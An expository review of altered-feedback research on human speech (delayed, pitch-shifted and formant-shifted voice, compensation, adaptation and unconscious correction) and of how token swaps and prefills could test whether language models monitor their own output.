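# Altering a language model's own output to test whether it monitors itself

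## How speakers and language models take in their own output

People hear themselves while they speak. Similarly, each word written by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next word. In both cases, an experimenter can change the output before the speaker or model takes it back in. For a speaker, this requires a microphone, a computer and headphones. The computer alters her voice, for example by raising its pitch or making one vowel sound like another, and plays the result into her ears almost immediately. For a language model, a few lines of code can replace the word it has just written with a different one.

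Speech scientists use the term altered feedback for giving a producer a changed version of its own output while it is still producing. They have used this method for decades to study self-monitoring, in which a producer tracks its own output in a way that depends on the output being its own. Researchers have begun to try the method on language models. A changed word might disrupt the model's output, or the model might correct the word, remark on it or continue without reacting, and it is hard to determine what any of these responses means.

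### Writing one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A much simpler program, the sampler, picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

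A setting called temperature controls how randomly the sampler picks each token. At temperature 1, the sampler draws each token with the probability the model computed. At any other temperature *T* above 0, it first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This favours the likelier tokens when *T* is below 1 and makes the probabilities more even when *T* is above 1. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

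A sampler outside the network draws each token from the probabilities the model computes. If the model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, its computation doesn't determine which one the sampler will draw. The model receives the drawn token only as input at the next step. If an experimenter replaces the token before then, the model has the probabilities it computed but no record of the token the sampler drew.

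Most systems cache internal states that the network computes at each token, so that later steps can look them up instead of running the whole context through the network again. Information from before an alteration can therefore reach the steps after it through the cache. An experimenter who edits an earlier word has to recompute the cached states from that word onwards, or the model will keep using states computed from the original word.

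In a chat, the model receives the whole conversation as one text, which special markers divide into turns for the user and for the assistant, the character whose lines the model writes. Both kinds of turn reach the network as tokens through the same input, but training treats them differently. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text that other people wrote. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that during this stage a model never encounters the consequences of its own output, so nothing rewards it for telling its own words from anyone else's. The later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant and typically train it on the assistant's turns alone. G. and Lindsey argue that a model trained this way could benefit from registering when it is the one writing, because what it writes now will affect what it has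 to work with later.

### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token was, given the model's predictions. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token, *s* = −ln *p*, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal rises as the probability falls. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the whole vocabulary. It measures how uncertain the model is before a token is chosen.

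Suppose the context reads "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the sum short, that the model considers only three continuations.

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.20 |
| a | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to an entropy of about 0.38 nats, after rounding. If the model had given all three options equal probability, the entropy would have been ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Suppose an experimenter forces in the word "scarf", and that a real model might give it a probability of one in a million. Its surprisal would then be 13.8 nats, far above anything in the table.

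When a model's tokens are sampled at temperature 1, their average surprisal should stay close to the average entropy over a long passage, because entropy is the expected surprisal. At lower temperatures, surprisal runs below entropy because the sampler favors likely tokens. Text from another source isn't sampled from the model's probabilities, so its surprisal need not match the entropy and is often higher. A model that tracked both quantities could therefore use them as evidence of whether it wrote a text. This evidence is fallible, because another writer who happened to choose the words the model gave the highest probability would also pass the test.

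### Own text, foreign text, prefills and swaps

Here, "own text" means text sampled from the model in the current context, and "foreign text" means text from any other source, whether a person or another model. Technical papers use the terms "on-policy" for own text and "off-policy" for foreign text. These terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

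Experimenters have two main ways of inserting text the model didn't write into its answer. A prefill is a passage that someone else wrote and placed in the assistant's turn as though the model had produced it. The model then continues from where the passage stops. Developers also use prefills for ordinary purposes, such as making an answer begin in a certain format. In a swap, the model produces a token and the experimenter replaces it before the model receives it back. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) bases its test on swaps. Each time the model writes "the", a program replaces it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continues from the corrupted text.

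After a prefill or a swap, the model writes its own text again, but the context it continues from includes text it did not write. This complicates measurement because one changed word can send the rest of the answer in a completely different direction, so an experimenter cannot simply compare it word for word with the answer the model would otherwise have given.

### What reaches a speaker

A speaker hears her own voice both through the air and through her skull. *Bone conduction facilitates self-other voice discrimination* (Orepic, Kannape and colleagues, 2023) describes two effects of the second path. Bone is thought to pass low frequencies better than high ones, so people hear their own voice as lower than others hear it, which is one reason a recording of it sounds strange. The speaker also feels her skull vibrate and her skin stretch. Through proprioception, the sense of the state of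 muscles and joints, she can also tell where her jaw and tongue are without hearing anything.

Altering what a speaker hears through headphones changes only part of the feedback she gets from her own speech. If an experimenter makes "head" sound like "had", she hears one vowel but still feels her tongue and jaw producing the other. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020) note in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* that bone conduction and proprioception may remain available for catching errors even when loud noise drowns out the voice. The speaker therefore still has some unaltered evidence of what she actually said. A language model receives a swapped token through its only input channel, so the only thing that could contradict the token is whatever the model computed before receiving it.

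### Finding out that something went wrong

The idea that a producer checks its output against a prediction began with research on eye movements. When the eyes move, the image on the retina shifts, yet the room appears to stand still. When a finger presses gently on the side of an eyeball, the room seems to jump. Hermann von Helmholtz's explanation, in modern terms, is that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, and discounts that shift. When a finger moves the eye, there is no such command, so the brain has no prediction to use. In *Monitoring and control in language production*, Nozari and Novick similarly define an efference copy as an internal copy of a motor command that serves to predict the consequences of the action.

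Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt provided the classic demonstration of the idea in what was in effect an early altered-feedback experiment. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* describes how they turned a fly's head upside down and held it there with wax. The fly circled in the light but moved more or less normally in darkness. They concluded that some mechanism compared the output of the fly's locomotor system with the motion its eyes detected, which the inverted head had reversed.

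Applied to speech, the theory holds that the brain predicts how an utterance will sound and feel, and treats a mismatch as an error. According to *Error-dependent modulation of speech-induced auditory suppression for pitch-shifted voice feedback*, the same comparison could also separate self from other, because sensations that match the prediction count as self-produced. Theorists disagree about where the prediction comes from. *The Role of Sensory Feedback in Developmental Stuttering* (Bradshaw, Lametti and McGettigan, 2021) contrasts models that derive it from a copy of the motor command with a model that derives it from the goal, the sound the speaker meant to make. If a speaker means "right" but selects "left", a prediction from the command will be "left" and will match the feedback, so only a comparison with the goal would reveal the error.

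A different answer is that speakers catch their errors by listening to themselves the way they listen to anyone else. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, drew this conclusion from 959 corrections that Dutch speakers made while describing patterns of coloured dots. In his "perceptual loop", the speaker's ordinary comprehension system parses what she says and recovers a message from it. A monitor then checks that message against the one she intended, and checks the wording against general standards of correct speech. If the mismatch is large enough, the monitor alerts the speaker, who stops and starts again. The loop also takes in inner speech, which is the phrase she has prepared but not yet voiced. Levelt included inner speech because people sometimes break off a wrong word at its first sound ("v- horizontal"), too early to have heard the mistake.

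Levelt had two reasons for preferring this arrangement to a set of monitors inside the production system. Speakers can already detect faults in other people's speech, so a second mechanism for detecting their own would be redundant. He also thought that speakers have access to what they intend and to the finished phrase, but to little in between. In one of his examples, a speaker describing a pattern says, "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black." Nothing is odd about the phrase "straight on red", so a listener who could not see the pattern would have no grounds for objecting to it. Speakers may parse their own speech the same way they parse other people's, but to catch an error like this they must compare it with what they intended to say.

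Both of these theories require a target to compare the output with, and Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, raises a problem with this. If the system already holds the right word in the same form as the wrong one, why did it not produce the right word? The theories can answer this for sounds, because the brain represents the movements of speech separately from how speech sounds. But Nozari sees no evidence of two separate sets of representations for word choice. The conflict account, which Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz set out in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (2011), needs no target. Choosing "cat" also partly activates "dog", which shares features of its meaning, and "rat", which shares both features of its meaning and sounds. Usually one word is much more active than the others. When several are almost equally active, an error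 is more likely, so the small difference in activation can itself be used to detect probable errors. Nozari compares this to a smoke detector, which signals a probable fire without any knowledge of what fire is.

Conflict theories were motivated partly by evidence from aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage. Some people with aphasia understand speech well but miss their own errors, and others show the reverse, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which catching errors depends on comprehension. Roelofs, who defends the comprehension-based view in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, points out that conflict theorists themselves accept that speakers can monitor speech they have voiced aloud by comprehending it. This matters for altered feedback because conflict arises while the speaker is choosing a word, and the experimenter changes the word afterwards. If a speaker chooses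 "green" without hesitation, hears "grey" and notices the change, some process other than conflict monitoring must have detected it. The closest equivalent to conflict in a language model is the entropy just before a token, which can't reveal a swap either, because swapping the token afterwards doesn't change it.

### Monitoring or sensitivity

Comparator accounts hold that producers find errors by comparing feedback with something they formed beforehand. In efference-copy theories this is a predicted sensation, and in Levelt's loop it is an intended message. Inferential accounts hold that producers work out what they said, and that they were the ones who said it, partly from the feedback itself. Their intention may have been vague, and hearing the words helps settle what it was. If a speaker doesn't notice that a word was altered, a comparator theorist would conclude that the comparison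 failed or that the change was too small to register, while an inferential theorist would suspect that the speaker now believes she said the altered word.

A reaction to an alteration is also ambiguous, which is the central problem in applying the method to language models. "The capital of Australia is scarf" would surprise any reader, whoever wrote it. If a model falters after such a swap, it may be tracking its own output, or it may only be sensitive to odd input and would falter at the same sentence in the user's turn. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which concerns artificial agents that learn to signal to one another, makes the same distinction between monitoring and "mere sensitivity" and proposes a control for it. Each agent normally receives an echo of the message it has just sent. Agents in a "yoked" group receive an echo with the same statistics, taken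 from their own messages in a different episode. If the yoked agents came to react to mismatches in the same way as the others, the presence of that kind of input would explain the reaction, rather than its relation to the agent's current message.

The opposite test alters a model's output without making it odd. An experimenter asks the model to name a colour and, after it writes "blue", changes the word to "green". A reader would find nothing wrong with "green" as an answer, so if the model objected, the objection would have to come from something it had computed about its own choice.

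## How speakers respond when their voice is altered as they speak

In a typical experiment, the speaker talks into a microphone a few centimetres from her lips, and a computer or a studio effects unit alters her voice before she hears it through headphones. The processing has to be fast because a long delay would itself disturb her speech. The delay is usually under 50 milliseconds (ms), according to Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026) in *Active inference and speech motor control*. Ning (2025) measured 14 to 20 ms between microphone and headphones in *The impact of musical expertise and directional isotropy …*.

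The speaker's natural voice still reaches her through the air and her skull, so experimenters try to drown it out. Ning played the altered voice 10 decibels louder than the speaker spoke. In *Articulatory effort modulates speech adaptation to auditory perturbations* (2026), Ronayette, Cignetti and colleagues played it at 80 decibels and added a steady 60-decibel hiss to cover the sound traveling through bone.

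Most of these experiments alter either the pitch of the voice or its vowels. Researchers measure changes in pitch in cents, with 100 cents to a semitone (the distance between neighbouring piano keys) and 1,200 to an octave (a doubling of frequency). The formula is cents = 1200 × log₂(*f*/*f*₀), where *f*₀ is the speaker's pitch just before the change. A voice that goes from 200 to 212 hertz (Hz) rises by about 100 cents.

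Vowels depend on formants, which are frequencies that the throat and mouth strengthen. The first formant falls as the tongue rises, and the second rises as the narrowest point of the mouth moves towards the lips (Kearney, Nieto-Castañón and colleagues, 2020, *A Simple 3-Parameter Model for Examining Adaptation in Speech and Voice Production*). A computer can raise the first formant of "head" until the word sounds like "had", without changing the pitch.

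### Delayed speech

The oldest of these alterations delays the speaker's voice without otherwise changing it. Bernard Lee reported in 1950 that people stumble when they hear their own speech a fraction of a second late. Speakers can detect a delay of 50 ms, but for most of them the disruption peaks at around 200 ms, according to *Group and individual variability in speech production networks during delayed auditory feedback*.

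In *Susceptibility to auditory feedback manipulations and individual variability* (Ozker and Hagoort, 2025), 40 Dutch speakers repeated sentences while hearing their own voices with and without a 200 ms delay. The delay slowed them from 5.2 to 4.3 syllables per second, and they spoke slightly louder and at a slightly higher pitch. Ozker and Hagoort suggest that speakers who slow down, pause or stretch their vowels under delay are trying to realign their movements with what they hear. Watching their own mouths on a screen slowed speakers a little further, although Ozker and Hagoort had expected it to help them cope.

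One long-standing explanation is that delayed speech disrupts speaking because its rhythm competes with the speaker's own, whatever the sounds are. Some early experiments supported this. In one, ten women read out lists of two vowels while hearing a tone that rose and fell in loudness with their speech, and delaying the tone slowed them as much as delaying their voices did. Bohland, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of delayed auditory feedback depend on both the rhythm and content …*, made the comparison with 38 speakers and more varied material. They replaced the voice with noise that rose and fell in loudness with it, which preserved the rhythm but removed the speech sounds.

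People spoke 0.8 to 0.9 syllables per second slower when they heard their own speech delayed by 200 ms. The share of utterances containing an error rose by 31 percentage points for nonsense syllables and 44 for sentences. Delaying the noise by 200 ms made speakers slightly faster, and they didn't make significantly more errors than with noise delayed by 25 ms. So the rhythm alone can't account for most of the disruption, at least in ordinary sentences. The experiment didn't include another person's speech, so it can't show whether the delayed sounds have to be the speaker's own.

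### Sudden shifts of pitch

A pitch shift has a direction, so an experimenter can see whether the speaker changes her own pitch to oppose it. A delay disrupts speech but gives her no obvious way to correct it. In a typical pitch-shift experiment, the speaker holds an "ah" for a few seconds, and at an unpredictable moment a computer raises or lowers the pitch of the voice she hears through headphones. Her own pitch typically starts to move the other way 100 to 150 ms later. This response is called compensation, which means a change that opposes an unexpected alteration within the same utterance. Speakers usually compensate without knowing it, even when they have been asked to ignore what they hear.

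Larger pitch shifts do not reliably make speakers compensate more. In *Voice F0 Responses to Manipulations in Pitch Feedback*, Burnett and colleagues (1998) tested shifts from 25 to 300 cents and found no systematic difference in the size or speed of the response. The loudness of the feedback and masking noise also made no significant difference. Lengthening the shift from 100 to 500 ms produced larger and longer responses, and Burnett and colleagues suspected that a second, slower reaction was adding to the first. *Pediatric Responses to Fundamental and Formant Frequency Altered Auditory Feedback* reports an average response below 60 cents across studies with shifts of up to 600 cents.

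Speakers also sometimes change their voice in the same direction as the shift, which researchers call a following response. Burnett and colleagues found that these responses became more common as shifts grew. They long seemed rare, partly because researchers averaged many trials before checking the direction of the response. One study that did so found following responses in only 2 of 60 averaged curves.

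Ning classified each trial separately instead. Thirty-six Mandarin speakers held a steady note or glided up or down while the computer shifted their voices by 100 cents for 200 ms. They opposed the shift on 50% of trials and followed it on 42%. Some of this may be chance, since a trial-by-trial count includes the ordinary wavering in anyone's voice. Even so, the neat opposing curve in many published figures is an average over trials that went both ways.

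In Ozker and Hagoort's study, the speakers who slowed down most under delayed feedback did not consistently react most strongly to pitch shifts. Delay and pitch shifts probably disturb different parts of speech production, so reliance on auditory feedback is unlikely to be a single trait that one test can measure.

### Sustained shifts of vowels and timing

When every utterance is altered in the same way, speakers begin to learn from the alteration. This is called adaptation, as distinct from compensation within a single utterance. John Houde and Michael Jordan showed it for vowels in 1998, using a method from research on arm movements. Their speakers said short words containing the vowel of "head" while a computer shifted the first two formants towards the vowel of either "heed" or "hod", and the speakers changed their vowels in the opposite direction. They still produced the changed vowels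 on trials where noise covered their voice. They couldn't have been reacting to what they heard on those trials, so they must have learned a new way of making the vowel.

In most later experiments, the speaker first hears her normal voice, then the computer increases the shift over a number of trials, holds it at its maximum and removes it. Her speech usually doesn't return to normal as soon as the shift is gone, and this after-effect is further evidence of learning. In one experiment that Kearney and colleagues analysed, 18 speakers said "bed", "dead" and "head" while the computer raised their first formant by 30%. On average they offset about 32% of the shift. Adults rarely do much better with vowels, although speakers holding a note for three seconds have offset more than 80% of a 100-cent pitch shift.

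Speakers may not respond to small shifts. When David Purcell and Kevin Munhall (2006) shifted the first formant by up to 200 Hz, speakers began to change their speech only when the shift reached 76 Hz on average. *Compensations to auditory feedback perturbations in congenitally blind and sighted speakers* (Trudeau-Fisette, Tiede and Ménard, 2017) describes this result and notes that the threshold varied widely between people. This threshold for changing one's speech may differ from the detection threshold, the smallest shift a speaker would report noticing.

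Speakers also correct the length of sounds. In *Differential contributions of the two cerebral hemispheres to temporal and spectral speech feedback control* (Floegel, Fuchs and Kell, 2020), speakers heard single vowels or consonants lengthened by about 50 ms in their headphones and responded by shortening them by about 3%. Other speakers heard the frequencies of the same sounds raised by up to 20% and responded by lowering them by a similar proportion. So a timing error doesn't have to disrupt speech as a 200 ms delay does. If the alteration affects one sound and leaves the speaker something specific to correct, she can oppose it as she would a shift in pitch.

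### Why the correction stops short

Speakers could physically counter changes to their voice more than they do. Ronayette and colleagues tested how much more by shifting vowels by up to 50%, well beyond the usual maximum of around 35%. French speakers named pictures of a knot (*nœud*) and a nose (*nez*) while the computer gradually raised the second formant of *nœud* until its vowel approached that of *nez*. They could counter this by rounding their lips more. To make rounding harder, the experimenters placed a short, squeezable tube between the speakers' lips, flexible in one session and stiffer in the other.

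Of the 32 people with usable recordings, 31 lowered their second formant in response. The main analysis covered the 21 who did so with extra lip-muscle activity in both sessions. In 62% of their sessions, the response levelled off or shrank. This began at an average shift of about 32%, when the response had reached about 10%. With the stiffer tube, speakers responded less to larger shifts, by up to 1.55 percentage points. Among the 11 speakers whose response levelled off in both sessions, it levelled off at a shift 9.3 percentage points smaller with the stiffer tube.

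The speakers' lip muscle activity levelled off at only about 56% of its maximum, so they had not run out of strength. Ronayette and colleagues conclude that people are willing to put only so much effort into correcting their speech. However, the stiff tube changed the size of the response only slightly, and the tubes had already altered the speakers' vowels before any shift began, so effort seems to be one limit among several.

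Conflict with how the movement feels is probably another reason speakers only partly correct the sound. To make a shifted "head" sound right, a speaker has to move her tongue to a position that feels wrong for "head". The more she corrects the sound, the larger this mismatch becomes, so she may settle somewhere in between. Trudeau-Fisette and colleagues cite an experiment that altered both the sound of speech and the path of the jaw, in which some speakers corrected strongly for the sound and little for the jaw, while others did the opposite. In their own study, ten people blind from birth changed their vowels more than the ten sighted participants did. They suggest that sighted people also learn what speech looks like, which gives them stricter targets for where the lips and tongue should be.

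Some researchers have proposed that responses level off because speakers only need to bring the sound back within the range that counts as the right vowel. This may contribute, but Ronayette and colleagues point out that responses also level off for changes that don't turn one speech sound into another, such as pitch shifts in languages without tones.

The last explanation is that a large shift may make the voice sound so unlike the speaker's that she treats it as someone else's, and so has no error of her own to correct. This could explain why responses stop growing, and also why some of them follow the shift. People who talk together tend to drift towards each other's pitch and vowels, which is called phonetic convergence. Bradshaw and colleagues note that this is the reverse of how speakers usually respond to their own altered voice. A speaker who hears a higher voice tends to raise her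 pitch if the voice is a companion's, but lower it if the voice is her own.

That contrast is some of the best evidence in this literature that ownership matters, because a voice a semitone higher isn't odd in itself. But attribution is unlikely to explain every following response. Ning's speakers followed on 42% of trials with a one-semitone shift, and they probably didn't keep changing their minds about whose voice it was. Bradshaw and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which responses formed a single distribution from opposing to following, not two separate groups. They suggest that speakers vary how much weight they give to what they hear relative to what they expected, and that a belief about its source is only one influence on that weight.

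### A simple model of the correction

Most theories of these results include some version of the comparator account. In its simplest form:

correction = gain × (predicted feedback − heard feedback)

The gain is the fraction of the error that the speaker corrects. Kearney and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.36 from an experiment in which 20 people heard their pitch shifted by up to 100 cents in either direction. Suppose a speaker is holding a steady note and her headphones raise it by 100 cents. With a gain of 0.36, she lowers her voice by 0.36 × 100 = 36 cents and still hears it 64 cents too high.

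The equation correctly predicts the direction of the correction and that it is partial, but it fails for large shifts. With a fixed gain, a shift of 300 cents should produce a correction of 108 cents, three times the correction for 100 cents, but Burnett and colleagues found no systematic growth. The equation also doesn't include learning, so it can't produce an after-effect.

The DIVA model ("directions into velocities of articulators"), which Frank Guenther and colleagues developed, adds stored commands and a second comparison based on how speech feels. Rowe and Guenther (2026), in *Using the DIVA model to better understand speech motor disorders*, explain why stored commands are necessary. A person can say "dilapidated" in about a second, which leaves less than 100 ms for each sound. Auditory feedback takes 100 to 150 ms to affect speech, so the movements for a sound are often over before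 feedback can change them. Adults can also speak intelligibly in loud noise or after losing their hearing. DIVA therefore relies mainly on stored commands and uses feedback to correct unexpected errors and gradually improve the commands.

Kearney and colleagues simplified DIVA to a model with three parameters. For the same pitch experiment, these were the gain of 0.36 for hearing, a gain of 0.45 for touch and position, and a learning rate of 0.20. The learning rate is the fraction of each correction that the speaker carries over into her next stored command. The table applies these parameters to a constant shift of 100 cents. All values in the table are in cents from the intended note.

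| Utterance | Stored command | Heard before correcting | Correction from hearing | Correction from feeling | Pitch produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, shifted | 0 | +100 | −36 | 0 | −36 |
| 2nd, shifted | −7 | +93 | −33 | +3 | −37 |
| 30th, shifted | −44 | +56 | −20 | +20 | −44 |
| 31st, normal | −44 | −44 | +16 | +20 | −8 |

On the first utterance, only hearing signals an error. A fifth of the resulting correction goes into the next stored command, so the second utterance starts 7 cents low. As the command moves further from normal, the movement feels increasingly wrong, and the second comparison produces a correction in the opposite direction. By the 30th utterance the two corrections cancel out, and the speaker has stopped learning although she still hears herself 56 cents too high. When the headphones return to normal, she starts 44 cents too low and corrects most of the error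 during the utterance, leaving an after-effect of 8 cents.

An experimenter can separate learned changes in the stored command from corrections based on feedback by measuring early, before feedback has had time to act. In the data behind this example, speakers offset 19% of an upward shift within the first 120 ms of voicing and 30% later in the note. Most of the early 19% must come from the stored command. For downward shifts, speakers offset about 51% at both times, so nearly all of that response was learned.

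Houde and Srikantan Nagarajan's state-feedback control model deals with slow feedback differently. In their model, the brain keeps a running estimate of where the tongue, lips and jaw are. It updates this estimate immediately from a copy of the motor command, which it also uses to predict the coming sound. If the sound doesn't match the prediction, the brain revises its estimate and uses it to move the mouth to where it should be. When a speaker saying "head" hears something closer to "had", the mismatch suggests that her tongue is too low, so she raises it. Hearing affects her movements only by changing this estimate.

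The two models differ in what counts as an error. DIVA compares the sound with a target covering a range of acceptable versions of a vowel, so speakers should not correct for a shift within that range. In state-feedback control, any departure from the predicted sound is an error. Bradshaw and colleagues describe an experiment that supports each model in part. Speakers responded more strongly when a shift turned their vowel into another vowel, as DIVA implies, but they also responded to shifts of the same size that didn't. Bradshaw and colleagues propose that the prediction covers a range of sounds, some more likely than others, so the error grows gradually towards the edge of a vowel's range.

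Bradshaw and colleagues also question the sharp division between compensation and adaptation, arguing that speakers always learn something from an error and learn more when it is consistent. Pooled data from experiments with more than 90 speakers showed that a single unpredictable shift slightly changed the next, unaltered utterance. Neither model predicts this, since in both, speakers learn only from errors that repeat.

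### The brain's response to its own voice

If speakers predict how they will sound, signs of the prediction should appear even when nobody alters the voice. About 100 ms after a sound begins, the auditory cortex produces a response that researchers can record from outside the head. Wang and Max (2026), in *Disorders of the Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum*, describe how this response to a person's own voice is smaller while she speaks than while she listens passively, an effect called speaking-induced suppression. The usual explanation is that the brain has already predicted the sound and responds mainly to any difference from the prediction.

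*Speech-Induced Suppression for Delayed Auditory Feedback in Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter* provides some evidence against the possibility that talking dulls hearing in general, without any prediction of a particular sound. Participants heard their voice normally and then again after 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 ms. In fluent speakers, the response to the repeated sound was relatively small at the two shorter delays and tended to grow as the delay increased. When the same people only listened, the response shrank with longer delays. The study's interpretation is that people still recognise their voice after half a second or more but may no longer hear it as the sound they have just made. The result favours a prediction but doesn't rule out general dulling, which could also make the response grow with delay if it wore off soon after speaking.

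## Correcting a change without noticing it

A speaker can correct a shift in her voice and still say, when asked, that she heard nothing unusual. The correction shows that her speech system registered the change, but not that she was aware of it. Researchers can measure the correction from a recording, but they have to rely on the speaker's report to judge her awareness, and that report depends heavily on how and when they ask her.

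### Measuring what speakers notice

The easiest way to check whether speakers noticed the shifts is to interview them after the session, but the method is weak. A speaker may have noticed a few shifts and forgotten them, or mistaken them for wobbles in her own voice and thought them not worth mentioning. Her answer also covers many utterances, so the researcher can't tell whether she noticed the shifts on the trials where she corrected them.

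A more precise method is to measure the speaker's detection threshold. The experimenter plays shifts of several sizes in random order, mixed with trials with no shift, and asks after each trial whether the pitch changed. The share of "yes" answers usually rises with the size of the shift, following an S-shaped psychometric curve. The threshold is the shift size at which the curve reaches a chosen level, often 75%. A staircase procedure finds the threshold in fewer trials by making the next shift smaller after a "yes" and larger after a "no".

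Some speakers say "yes" at the slightest suspicion, while others wait until they are sure. The trials without a shift reveal this difference, because speakers who say "yes" readily also produce more false alarms. Signal detection theory uses both rates to estimate sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The table gives invented results for two speakers who both hear shifts of 20 cents.

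| Speaker | "Yes" when shifted | "Yes" when not shifted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 31% | 7% | 1.0 |
| Bold | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |

The cautious speaker reports no shift in more than two thirds of the shifted utterances, yet she is just as sensitive to shifts as the bold speaker. In a forced-choice test, each speaker would hear two utterances, only one of them shifted, and have to say which it was. Neither could answer "no", and under the usual assumptions both would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

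### Shifts that speakers do not report

Researchers often cite Hafke (2008) as evidence of unconscious correction. Hafke's trained singers corrected shifts of only 9 cents, less than a tenth of a semitone, although they often reported hearing no change. But Suchý, Behroozmand and Railo (2025), in *Conscious and unconscious perception of pitch shifts in auditory feedback during vocalization*, point out that Hafke's analysis included trials on which the singers noticed the shift. Those trials could have produced some or all of the average correction. Also, 9 cents may not be far below what people can hear. In 2018 Scheerer and Jones found that untrained speakers corrected shifts of 10 cents and detected shifts of 15 cents, as measured by d′.

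Xu, Tachibana and colleagues (2020), in *Unconscious and Distinctive Control of Vocal Pitch and Timbre*, altered each vowel from beginning to end, because a sudden jump in the middle may be easier to notice than a voice that is slightly off throughout. In some trials they shifted the pitch and formants of 40 untrained speakers together by 25 to 100 cents, and in others only the formants, by 50 to 200 cents. The speakers then compared recordings of their normal and altered voices and said whether the pitch, the timbre, both or neither had changed. Twenty-two speakers heard no difference when the shift was 25 cents in either direction, yet they had corrected their pitch for it.

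Some speakers also noticed a change but misidentified it. When only the formants were shifted, by 200 cents, about half the speakers reported a change in pitch. As a group, however, they had corrected the second formant and made no reliable correction of pitch, so their corrections were more accurate than their reports.

Playback doesn't reliably show what speakers notice while speaking, though. Scheerer and Jones's participants detected shifts of 15 cents while vocalizing but needed 25 cents when they only listened. Some of Xu's 22 speakers may have noticed the shift while speaking and missed it in the recording.

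A forced choice during the session avoids this problem. In *Voice F0 responses to actual versus consciously perceived auditory feedback pitch shifts*, Burnett and Madonia (2006) shifted the pitch of the voice speakers heard as they vocalized, up or down at random, by 50 cents for 100 ms, and had them press a button to report the direction. Most speakers did no better than chance, yet all of them moved their own pitch in the direction opposite to the shift.

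This is better evidence than a "no" in an interview, but speakers might have heard a brief disturbance without being able to tell which way it went. A score at chance is also weak evidence if the test is short. A speaker whose true accuracy was 60% would score significantly above chance in only about a third of tests with 40 trials, compared with about 86% of tests with 200.

Experimenters can also hide a large change by introducing it slowly. Ronayette and colleagues raised the second formant by 5% per block of 15 words to keep speakers unaware of the change for as long as possible. In *Auditory-motor adaptation to frequency-altered auditory feedback occurs when participants ignore feedback*, Keough, Hawco and Jones (2013) lowered the pitch of the feedback by 2 cents per trial until it was a semitone too low. Earlier work had suggested that people generally don't notice steps this small,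 but the speakers still corrected the shift. However, a speaker who misses every step may still notice that her voice has ended up a semitone off, and think her own pitch has drifted. Asking her only at the end wouldn't reveal when she noticed.

### Noticed and unnoticed shifts of the same size

Suchý and colleagues measured correction and awareness on the same trials. Thirty people held an "oo" for about four seconds, and after a second and a half the computer raised their pitch and kept it raised. The researchers had first used a staircase procedure to find the shift that each speaker reported about 60% of the time, which averaged 23 cents. Each speaker then completed 300 trials, two thirds with their own threshold shift and the rest with either no shift or an obvious one of 200 cents. After every trial, they rated what they had heard from 0 (no change) to 3 (very confident of a change).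 Because each speaker's threshold shift stayed the same, its size could not explain any difference between the trials on which they noticed it and those on which they didn't.

Speakers corrected the shift even on trials they rated 0. The size of the correction varied with the rating only between 494 and 694 ms after the shift began, when corrections were almost 2 cents larger on trials rated 3 than on trials rated 0. It is unclear whether noticing the shift caused the larger correction, because speakers might have both noticed more and corrected more on trials when they were listening more closely.

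The ratings also depended on each speaker's standard for saying that she had heard nothing. Suchý and colleagues stressed the difference between 0 and 1 (perhaps a change, but unsure) so that speakers would not rate a faint impression as 0. Even so, the individual thresholds ranged from 1 to 71 cents. A change of 1 cent is probably too small for anyone to hear reliably in a naturally wavering voice, so the speaker with that threshold probably reported changes very readily. Suchý and colleagues think a forced-choice test would have measured the thresholds more precisely.

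Reports can make speakers seem less aware than they are, but forced choice can make them seem more aware, because a speaker may guess correctly using information she isn't aware of. The case for unconscious correction is strongest when speakers deny hearing a change and also can't guess it. Burnett and Madonia come closest to this in the speakers who guessed at chance, but they tested only the direction of the shift.

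Brain recordings can't settle the matter either. On the trials that speakers rated 0, scalp electrodes picked up no clear response to the shift. But the speakers still corrected it, so their brains must have registered it in a way the electrodes missed.

### Speakers told not to correct

Speakers correct a change to the sound of their voice even when they know about it and have been told not to, which suggests that the correction isn't a deliberate choice. In *Talkers alter vowel production in response to real-time formant perturbation* (2009), Munhall and colleagues had 50 people say "head" while a computer made it sound like "had" in their headphones. One group knew nothing about the change. A second was told that their voices might sound different and that they should ignore the headphones. The experimenters explained the change in detail to a third group and told them not to compensate.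 All three groups compensated, and the study found no difference in how much, though with 50 people split between three groups it could have missed a modest effect of the instructions.

Keough and colleagues found the same for pitch. They asked 15 trained singers and 15 non-singers to match a sung note while a computer lowered their voices by a semitone, either suddenly or in 2-cent steps. In some blocks the participants were told to compensate, and in others to ignore what they heard and sing normally. When told to ignore the shift, neither group could suppress the correction, and both still showed adaptation in the first 50 ms of each note, before feedback could affect their singing.

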